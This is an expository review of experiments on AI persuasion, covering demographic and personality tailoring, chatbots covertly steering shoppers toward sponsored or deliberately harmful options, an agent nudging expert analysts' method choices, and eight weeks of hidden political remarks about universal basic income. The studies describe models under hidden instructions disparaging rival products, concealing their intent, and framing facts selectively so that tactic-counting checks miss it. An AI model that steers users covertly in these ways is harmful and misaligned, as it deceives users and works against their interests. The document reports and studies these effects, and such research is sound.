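*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes an experiment with 8,587 Americans on four political issues. Some participants read a generic argument of about 200 words written by GPT-4. Others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to them using one to nine facts, such as their age, religion, occupation and party. A smaller group read arguments tailored to the wrong facts, and a control group read nothing.

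| Effect in percentage points | Generic argument | Tailored to the right facts | Tailored to the wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the correctly tailored arguments moved people 1.4 points less than the generic ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On China and NATO, the tailored arguments were significantly less persuasive. Each extra fact given to GPT-4 added about 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

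Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may predict poorly what particular groups believe. Or it may predict a group's most common view correctly but write as if every member held it, so that a Democrat who doesn't fit the stereotype finds the message off-putting.

Argyle and colleagues got a similar result in two experiments with 3,681 Americans in total, one on immigration and one on teachers bringing their political views into the classroom. Some participants read a message written by GPT-4, which was either generic or tailored to their background, including income, religion, home city and party. Others talked with a chatbot that had the same background information. Neither the tailored messages nor the chatbots clearly beat the generic message. Every approach moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, except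 for one style of conversation that failed on immigration.

Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarise each message's main argument in one sentence. The summaries of generic and tailored messages overlapped heavily. The researchers wanted this overlap because it meant that neither group got better arguments. But it also suggests that GPT-4 used information about people mainly to change how it presented an argument, and rarely to choose a different one. A persuader that chose a different argument for each person might gain more from tailoring.

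### A debate experiment and its correction

One well-publicised result seemed to show the opposite. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people each debate either another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

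The researchers measured the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate, meaning the chance that this happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. These odds were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with the six facts than when it was a human without them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher than with a human without them, but this difference could be due to chance.

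The 81.2% therefore combines two things, the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the facts. The second is the effect of tailoring, and dividing one figure by the other isolates it:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.487, or 48.7% higher odds

The paper originally reported this difference as statistically significant, with a P-value of 0.04. In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues explain that they made a calculation error and the correct value is 0.07. If tailoring had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher odds, so with only about 150 people in each GPT-4 group, the experiment can't show whether tailoring is useless or very powerful.

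*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, misreads the larger number, 81.2%, as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive. Its own experiment can't test that claim because it tailors the messages in all its AI conditions. An AI persuading better than a human is also poor evidence that tailoring works, since *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that language models outperformed humans at writing donation appeals across levels of personalisation.

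### Opinions and the reasons for them

A person's own account of why she holds a view should be more useful than her age. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their large British experiments, using three methods:

1. They added the person's initial rating of the policy, and her written explanation of it, to the chatbot's prompt.
2. They fine-tuned models on past conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further details, including age, party, trust in AI and how important the issue was to the person.
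3. They gave the same information to the reward model that chose among the chatbot's possible replies.

Across all three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, making the chatbots about 5% more persuasive. The confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64 points, so the gain is probably real, but no single method added more than one point. Instructing the chatbots to give facts and evidence helped about five times as much as tailoring.

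This result may understate how much it helps to know a person's reasons. Someone who opposes net zero because of her gas bill will probably mention the bill in her first or second message, and the untailored chatbot can then respond to it. Since both chatbots could learn her reasons by talking to her, the experiment measured only the value of knowing them in advance. A written message can't adapt this way, so tailoring should matter more for written messages. But Hackenburg and Margetts found no clear gain from tailoring them by demographics, and neither did Argyle and colleagues.

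A gain this small is also very hard to detect. If the opinions of people who started with the same view have a standard deviation of about 15 points after the conversation, an experiment would need about 19,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.43-point gain. Hackenburg and Margetts had about 1,400 people reading generic arguments, and Argyle and colleagues had just over 300 per group in each experiment. Their results are therefore compatible with a small benefit from tailoring, though Argyle and colleagues would probably have detected a benefit of two points or more.

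### Personality

Experiments on personality have produced the most consistently positive results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 to write an iPhone advertisement "for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet. They showed both to 120 people and asked which was more effective. People who were more extraverted tended to choose the advertisement written for extraverts. Matching also worked for openness to experience and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

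The researchers then asked 192 people how much they would spend on an iPhone after reading the extraverted advertisement. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion said they would spend $33 more. But these participants had seen four advertisements in turn and could compare them. In a stricter study, 320 people each saw only one version of an iPhone advertisement and one version of a speech on climate change. They still rated a message that suited them as more effective, but the effect on how much they would spend or donate was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

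When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a fuller personality profile, it listed appeals to one trait after another instead of combining them, so they used only each person's most unusual trait. More information may therefore help only if the model can work out which parts matter.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tested whether political advertisements were more persuasive when matched to a single trait, openness to experience. People found real Facebook advertisements slightly more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness. The effect was less than half as large for versions rewritten by ChatGPT, and too small to distinguish from zero for versions by the older GPT-3.

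Simchon and colleagues estimate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. They count someone as persuaded if that person rates the advertisement above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale. They did not measure whether participants changed their views or votes.

Telling people that a message has been tailored seems to protect them little. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities, and this made no detectable difference to their preferences. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for pop-up warnings on political advertisements.

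### Why the results differ

The measured benefit of tailoring depends on what the tailored message is compared with. In the NATO example, arguments tailored to the right facts beat arguments tailored to the wrong facts by 4.7 points, but did 2.8 points worse than generic arguments. The first comparison alone would suggest that tailoring works very well. Most of the personality studies made the first kind of comparison, between messages written for different sorts of people. An institution deciding whether personal data is worth collecting should care about the second, because it can send everyone a good generic message without knowing anything about them.

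The studies also measured different outcomes. The personality studies mostly asked people how persuasive a message seemed, whereas the demographic studies asked for their views on the issue. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats these as separate outcomes, and cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. Simchon and colleagues defend their ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions. A correlation of that size means the ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in attitudes or intentions.

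Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, have argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected to find nothing, because they used simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answer that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have this information about voters but usually lack personality scores. They agree that better models or richer data might make tailoring work. Settling the dispute would require giving the same model demographic facts about some people and personality scores for others, then measuring how far each kind of tailored message moves opinions compared with a generic one.

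*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that differences in how studies use personal information may also explain the conflicting findings. For example, a chatbot can build someone's job or family into its argument, or it can adjust its tone without mentioning either. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 never to mention the personal information it was given, as a campaign might do to hide its targeting. This may have ruled out the most effective uses of the information.

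Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues take their small gain as evidence that people respond to messages in much the same way, which would mean that targeting can add little. But the model may instead have predicted poorly which message suits whom. If there were only two messages and the model picked the better one 75% of the time, a gain of 0.43 points would imply that the better message was just 1.7 points more persuasive than the other. If it picked correctly only 55% of the time, the difference would be 8.6 points, and a more accurate model could gain far more.

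Some evidence supports each reading. Hackenburg and Margetts cite 59 experiments on political advertising that found small effects whatever the message and whoever received it. They also cite a study by Tappin and colleagues in which targeted messages beat untargeted ones on some issues. Tappin and colleagues first tested messages on people, then used machine learning to choose among them for different groups. This method may work better than asking a language model to guess what a 50-year-old Democrat will find convincing.

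### Months of conversation

None of these experiments gave the persuader the months of private conversation with a person, and the chance to try different messages on her, that a large platform can have. Someone's age and party reveal little about which argument on tariffs would persuade her. A year of chats might show how she made similar decisions, whose advice she trusts and what she worries about. Argyle and colleagues accept that tailoring might be more effective with some hard-to-obtain piece of background information, or with repeated contact.

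The closest test so far is Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of all of each person's earlier sessions. Another group's received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a survey of about 26 minutes on the person's personality, life events and hobbies. The control group's chatbot had no information from earlier days.

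Over the five days, people's views of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed mainly because they kept using it, and personalisation mattered less. But personalisation did affect how receptive people were to advice and how they shared information, and the two versions had different effects. The researchers also describe an earlier trial in which giving an AI access to past chats made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, though they didn't find it more appealing. Memory might therefore increase an institution's influence by changing people's relationship with the AI, even if it does little to make the AI's arguments more persuasive.

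This experiment falls far short of what a platform could do. The chatbots gave advice and did not argue for a position. By the last day, the chatbot with memory had summaries of at most 80 minutes of conversation. The researchers also designed the experiment to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be 7.5 points, about 17 times the gain from tailoring in the British experiments. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues lasted much longer, but tested covert persuasion, not personalisation.

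Developers are already designing systems that learn what works on each person. *MERIT* (2026) describes a persuasive agent that records, for each persona it talks to, what they discussed, how trusting and receptive the persona currently is, which strategies have worked, and how it makes concessions. A company could keep the same records on a customer, though success with a persona would not show that the method works on people.

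Even with such records, a platform could learn only so much from one person. Suppose her response to each attempt varies by 15 points for unrelated reasons, such as her mood. To have an 80% chance of detecting that stories persuade her 2 points more than statistics do, the platform would need about 880 attempts with each. It would have to combine her results with those of similar people, which is roughly what the personalised reward model did in the British experiments. Unlike that model, a platform could switch strategies from one person to the next and learn from many more conversations.

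## Experiments on hidden steering by an assistant

In most experiments so far, a chatbot openly argued for a position. People who ask an assistant to help them choose are less on guard, because they assume that the advice is for their benefit. Several experiments have tested what happens when the assistant's advice is not for the user's benefit.

The experiment closest to the laptop store involved books. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who often read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books they saw as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better on average than the others, and someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

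Participants shopped in one of five ways:

1. An ordinary search page showed ten results at a time, with the two sponsored books at the top.
2. A chatbot put sponsored books first in a row of recommendations but described every book neutrally.
3. A chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.
4. The same persuasive chatbot came with a warning that it would promote some products, and with a "Sponsored" label on those books.
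5. A persuasive chatbot had further instructions to hide what it was doing.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and no model was clearly more persuasive than another. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table shows the share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

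| | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

### Ranking, praise and neglect

Ranking alone had little effect. The search page's 22.4% is indistinguishable from chance, and the neutral chatbot was not reliably better than the search page. But each of the chatbot's searches returned only five books, so people could easily look at all of them. Ranking probably matters more in a store with hundreds of laptops, where few shoppers look through all the results.

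The instruction to persuade added 34.4 percentage points to the neutral chatbot's figure, with the same screen and catalogue. To find out how, Salvi and colleagues compared how the models described sponsored and other books within each conversation. The models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books. They also claimed more often that these books suited the reader (by 65 points) or were popular (by 33 points), but they rarely made things up.

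The models added caveats or warnings to non-sponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

Caveats about rival books were the best predictor that someone would choose a sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions of rivals and then by personalised appeals. The researchers conclude that the models persuaded people more by running down the alternatives than by praising the sponsored books. However, the models praised the sponsored book in nearly every conversation, which left few conversations without praise for comparison. They also chose their techniques in response to each reader, so these findings are only correlations. An experiment could settle which technique persuades more by allowing some chatbots only to praise the sponsored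 books and others only to add caveats about rivals.

Describing rival books flatly is close to omitting them, but readers could still see those books and ask about them. Omission might work even better, because users wouldn't know to ask about a rival the assistant never mentioned, but this experiment didn't test it.

### How much the readers cared

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the five groups. Salvi and colleagues see this as evidence that the persuasive chatbots had really convinced people, since those steered to a book valued it as much as other participants valued theirs.

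But the same figures show that most people preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked, although the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40. Choices people barely care about should be easy to steer. The book shopper also lost little by taking the sponsored book, which had come up in a search for what she wanted. The laptop shopper has more at stake and would presumably ask harder questions.

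When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasive groups and by about 1 point among those who had used the search page. Most of those who had kept a book at first still wanted it.

### What disclosure and concealment did

The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The labelled and unlabelled chatbots were also tested in separate studies a few weeks apart, which adds a little uncertainty. Disclosure may have helped somewhat, but even a 12-point fall would have left about half of participants choosing a sponsored book.

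People scored only 35.1% at spotting sponsored books, even though the books were labelled. Perhaps they saw the labels but didn't think of an openly promoted book as evidence of bias. The researchers similarly suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. Readers can see from a label which product someone paid to promote, but not that the lukewarm description of the book next to it was part of the promotion.

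Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. The secretive chatbot gave rival books nearly normal descriptions and made fewer personal appeals, and the share of participants choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%. Measured against the 20% expected by chance, the steering effect fell by about half. The share of participants who noticed any bias also fell, from 22.3% to 14.6%, so a store that worries about its reputation might accept the weaker effect.

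### Steering people towards a bad option

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that steered people towards options the researchers had designed to be harmful. Each of the 233 participants made three shopping decisions or three emotional ones while playing a person whose needs the researchers had written in advance.

One shopping decision was which fitness tracker to buy. The best option met the person's needs and budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap product that didn't exist, an over-budget one with unnecessary features, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. In the emotional decisions, such as how to respond to criticism at work, the best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the others were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

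Participants rated all four options, talked to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The first assistant had instructions to help the participant. The second had a hidden goal, expressed as a score: 100 points for getting the participant to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and nothing for the best one. The third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation strategies. All three had the participant's results from a short personality test.

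| Share of decisions | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% or 35.8% | 61.4% or 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Shopping: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The table gives two figures where the paper's abstract and results section differ. By either figure, the hidden goal made harmful shopping decisions far more common.

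Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more easily swayed in financial decisions than in emotional ones. They base this on the overall rate of harmful switches, which was higher in shopping even with the neutral assistant. The hidden goal's effect is the difference from the neutral assistant, which was about 30 percentage points for emotional decisions and between 26 and 33 for shopping. By that measure, people seem about equally easy to steer in both.

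The second and fourth rows show that the neutral assistant moved people to the best option in around 30% of decisions, while the manipulative assistants did so far less often. People with a biased assistant therefore also miss the good advice that an honest one would have given them.

Adding the list of strategies made no detectable difference to people's decisions. An operator would not need to know any psychology, since GPT-4o could pursue the hidden goal without the list. But each of the six groups had only about 39 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the list.

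Participants in this experiment spent no money and didn't have to live with their choices. The needs they were shopping for weren't their own, and they couldn't look up the products, which had no brand names. Around 30% of shopping decisions got worse even after honest help from the neutral assistant, so some participants were probably confused by the scenarios or not paying much attention.

### How often a model manipulates and how often it works

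Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro is much larger, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Akbulut and colleagues gave each participant one of three tasks. Some considered a public policy. Others divided a hypothetical $1,000, or the local equivalent, between a steady investment fund and a risky one. The rest chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

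The model had a covert goal in every conversation, such as getting the person to prefer the risky fund. For one group, its instructions also included manipulative tactics, and for the other, they forbade it to deceive people or invent facts. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments. Participants could then act on their views with what they believed was real money, by donating part of their bonus to a cause, investing an extra bonus or giving up some of it for a trial of the supplement.

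The researchers measured the assistant's propensity to manipulate by having another model check each reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the assistant was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't.

The next table shows efficacy. Its first three rows cover people who had initially leaned against the model's or the cards' side.

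| | One-sided cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed their preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed their preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to a policy cause | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested their extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy, one version of the model gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, and the share of people who changed sides was 3 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates (propensity) and how well it works (efficacy) need separate tests. A regulator who counted tactics would have judged the more manipulative version far more dangerous, although the two were about equally persuasive on policy.

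On supplements, however, the version with tactics changed many more minds than the version without them. The type of tactic may matter too. On policy, people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Again, these are correlations, and the model may have used guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

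I think the more important explanation is that the list of eight tactics doesn't include selective use of facts. A persuader could praise one fund warmly, describe the other in a single dull sentence and still score zero. In the book experiment, that kind of neglect was among the best predictors of what people chose. A model with a low propensity score might therefore steer people quite effectively. The scores are also rough. The checking model was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.

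The cards in the supplements task looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which made it harder for the model to outperform them. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable in that task, perhaps because of its safety training on health. The weak results on supplements therefore don't show that people are more careful with their health than with their savings. Results also varied by country. India differed from both Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't safely assume that a test result from one country holds in another.

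### False urgency

An assistant can create a sense of urgency, as shops do when they tell customers that only two of an item are left. There is little evidence on how well this works for a chatbot. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the assistant with the list of strategies used urgency in only 3.0% of its replies about shopping and 0.3% of those about emotional problems. It much more often made an option sound pleasant or diverted attention.

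*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference across 13 models in 1,000 invented situations, some about what to buy. On a scale from 0 to 10, false urgency averaged below 1, while flattering feedback averaged above 3. Another model simulated the people in those conversations, so the scores measure how models tend to behave rather than what works on humans.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 120 people that tested several kinds of pressure, including urgency. On a vulnerability index from 0 to 1, messages with emotional urgency scored 0.53, appeals to authority 0.58 and neutral messages 0.22. But the index combines compliance, misplaced trust and emotional reactions, so a message that alarmed people without changing what they did would still score higher. The scores therefore don't measure how much a false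 deadline would increase a store's sales.

### Suggested wording

An assistant can also steer someone by suggesting how to finish her sentences. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a GPT-3 writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts on other issues, including the death penalty.

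The writer accepts or adapts each suggestion and the result looks like her own work, which makes this different from being told what to think. People often come to believe what they have written, which might explain why the survey answers shifted too. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) reports that warning people about a biased AI does not make them better at avoiding its effects.

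### Experts and a coin flip

One might expect expertise to help more than a warning. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) described a test of this with 50 professional analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data. They worked with Claude Code to judge whether an advice programme had raised farm productivity in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

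Along the way, they had to make four choices with no single right answer. One was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the AI agent would favour. Its hidden system prompt told it to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

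The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four choices, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had made no difference. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, also express this as an effect of 72 percentage points, which is the difference between the share of analysts who chose an option when the coin favoured it (about 86%) and the share who chose it when the coin went against it (about 14%).

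Some of this was probably indifference. If two methods are equally defensible, an analyst who accepts the agent's suggestion saves time and loses nothing. But when analysts had already taken a side, they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Experience, education and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence.

The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance. Its preferences on method may have mattered more for the outcome. In an exploratory analysis, the method preferences alone predicted 82% of the analysts' recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation, though the 82% is a rough figure because there were only 50 analysts. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. For instance, advice that makes farmers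 spend more on fertiliser might look good per hectare and bad per dollar. An institution could therefore influence a conclusion through technical choices made an hour earlier, without arguing for it.

The analysts had good reason to rely on the agent. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. Analysts who saw these benefits could reasonably place some trust in the agent on matters of judgement too.

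The experiment doesn't show that experts would accept a bad method, since every option was defensible and the agent was honest. It is also small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

### Whether people notice

In the book experiment, only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot without labels said they had noticed any bias. Of the books these people identified as promoted, 80% were sponsored. So people had more trouble suspecting bias than identifying the promoted books once they suspected it.

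Some participants in Sabour and colleagues' study mentioned hidden motives without being asked. In the shopping task, 13.2% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal did so, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also had a list of strategies and none of those with the neutral assistant. The list apparently made the manipulation easier to notice but no more effective. In the emotional task, fewer than 10% mentioned hidden motives. These percentages aren't comparable with those from the book experiment, because an unprompted comment is a stricter test than a direct question.

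Whether the analysts noticed the agent's influence is less clear than some reports imply, such as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* ("Experts follow the agent without noticing", 2026). When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But an analyst asked why she used a method would naturally give a statistical reason, even if she remembered who suggested it. The answers show that a manager who reads her report won't learn how much the agent influenced it, but not that she was unaware of the influence herself.

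None of the analysts could have noticed the coin flip. They could see that the agent favoured one option, but could not tell whether this came from its training, the data or somebody's instructions.

### Purchases and politics

These effects look much larger than the shifts of a few points in some of the political experiments, and part of the difference comes from the tasks. Everyone in the book experiment wanted a book, asked for recommendations and made a choice minutes later. In the earlier formula for total influence, the share exposed was 100%, and the effect had to last only until the person chose.

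Participants also had few other sources of advice. Salvi and colleagues asked them not to look up the books online, and Akbulut and colleagues stopped people from leaving the browser window. Real shoppers can read reviews or ask a friend. They may become more suspicious after a few disappointing purchases, whereas the book experiment covered a single session.

Most participants probably had no favourite among the books on offer, while many voters have supported the same party for years. The DeepMind results partly support this explanation. Few people have opinions about an invented investment fund, and the model changed participants' preferred fund more often than the side they took on a policy. But the model was least successful with the supplements, which were just as unfamiliar, so a lack of prior opinions can't be the whole explanation.

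Real stores share one of the experiment's main advantages, because their customers come wanting to buy something. If a tenth of a bookshop's customers used its assistant, and it raised their rate of choosing sponsored books by 38.8 percentage points, as the persuasive chatbot did compared with the search page, the share of all customers choosing sponsored books would rise by about 4 points (0.1 × 38.8). If the real effect were only a quarter as large, the share would still rise by about 1 point. In either case, the shop would need no advertising to start the conversations.

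An assistant that favours a tax policy can steer users only when the subject comes up, which happened only occasionally in the eight-week political experiment by Velez and colleagues, and the effect must then last until an election. A large effect on book choices is therefore weak evidence of whether the same assistant could change how its users vote. The difference between the two cases would be smaller for a voter who asks an assistant on election morning how to vote on a ballot measure she has never heard of. Much like someone choosing a book, she has asked for advice on the very matter being steered, has no strong view of her own and will decide within hours.

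## Field experiments lasting weeks

An assistant that people use every day could mention a policy many times, if relevant topics come up in their conversations. Velez and colleagues built an assistant to test how much this would change people's opinions. It worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could bring along a summary of their preferences from whichever assistant they already used. For the first four weeks they earned money by completing small tasks with the new one, such as planning a trip, and their trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of the active users into three groups:

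1. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
2. Another 1,106 people used the same assistant without the instruction.
3. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but their final survey included one conversation with a chatbot that argued overtly against their view of UBI.

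Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Politicians rarely discuss it, so few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it relates to everyday subjects like jobs, bills and automation. They instructed the assistant to watch for those subjects, mention UBI in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation. A second model checked whether each mention seemed natural. If it rated a mention in a reply's last paragraph as forced, the software deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

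| Shift towards the side argued | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| On a yes-or-no item about $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval for the yes-or-no item | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations is only just distinguishable from zero. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect and no sign that one was building.

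The right-hand column also helps to explain the gap between experiments and ordinary use. Tadepalli had argued a week earlier that AI's persuasiveness in studies does not carry over to the real world. Here, the same pool of participants, asked about the same policy, moved about ten times as far after one overt conversation as after eight weeks of passing remarks. The gap must therefore be due mainly to what people heard and when, rather than to survey participants being unusually easy to persuade.

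### How often the subject came up

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and, a week later, put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home screen. Participants in every group saw these additions. By the end, 60% of the covert group had taken part in at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching this share without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

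Even the 60% figure overstates how many people heard an argument, because some mentions were evenly balanced. This happened especially when the assistant was supposed to oppose UBI, since it often described the policy's benefits before expressing any doubt. In the covert group, 44% had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and the whole group averaged 1.2 such conversations per person over eight weeks.

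Most political issues would have offered fewer openings. On the researchers' platform, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. About 0.7% concerned the 2026 midterm elections. Commercial assistants show a similar pattern. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about six weeks before the midterms:

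| Subject of the conversation | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Request for a voting recommendation | 0.01% |

People mostly use ChatGPT for practical help. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classification of more than 1.1 million conversations in which practical guidance, looking things up and writing made up about 77% of use.

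A tiny share of conversations can still matter when the total is very large. If an assistant had 50 million American conversations a day (an invented figure) and 0.01% of them included a request for advice on how to vote, that would be 5,000 conversations a day.

Exposure was also low partly because the assistant was cautious about raising UBI. The researchers estimate that each participant had about 18 conversations in which something they wrote gave the assistant an opening to mention the policy, and it did so in only 11% of them. An operator that used every opening could have mentioned UBI roughly nine times as often, though its users would probably have become suspicious sooner.

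### Why the mentions did so little

Rare exposure explains only part of the small effect. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, its average effect on those it reached was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

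The assistant's mentions of UBI were also short, typically 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. But people who saw the assigned argument at all saw it 2.7 times on average, or roughly 150 words in total. That is about 70% as much text as the overt group received, for about 20% of the effect, so the number of words can't fully explain the smaller effect. A remark about UBI at the end of advice on a household budget is easy to skim, and the reader has no reason to answer it or think of objections.

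Many of the remarks were also weeks old by the final survey, whereas the overt group answered the questions straight after their conversation. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey (about 0.14 for those the argument reached), and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous seven days. People who talked to the assistant about money just before the survey may differ from other participants, but the pattern is consistent with the effect of each remark fading quickly.

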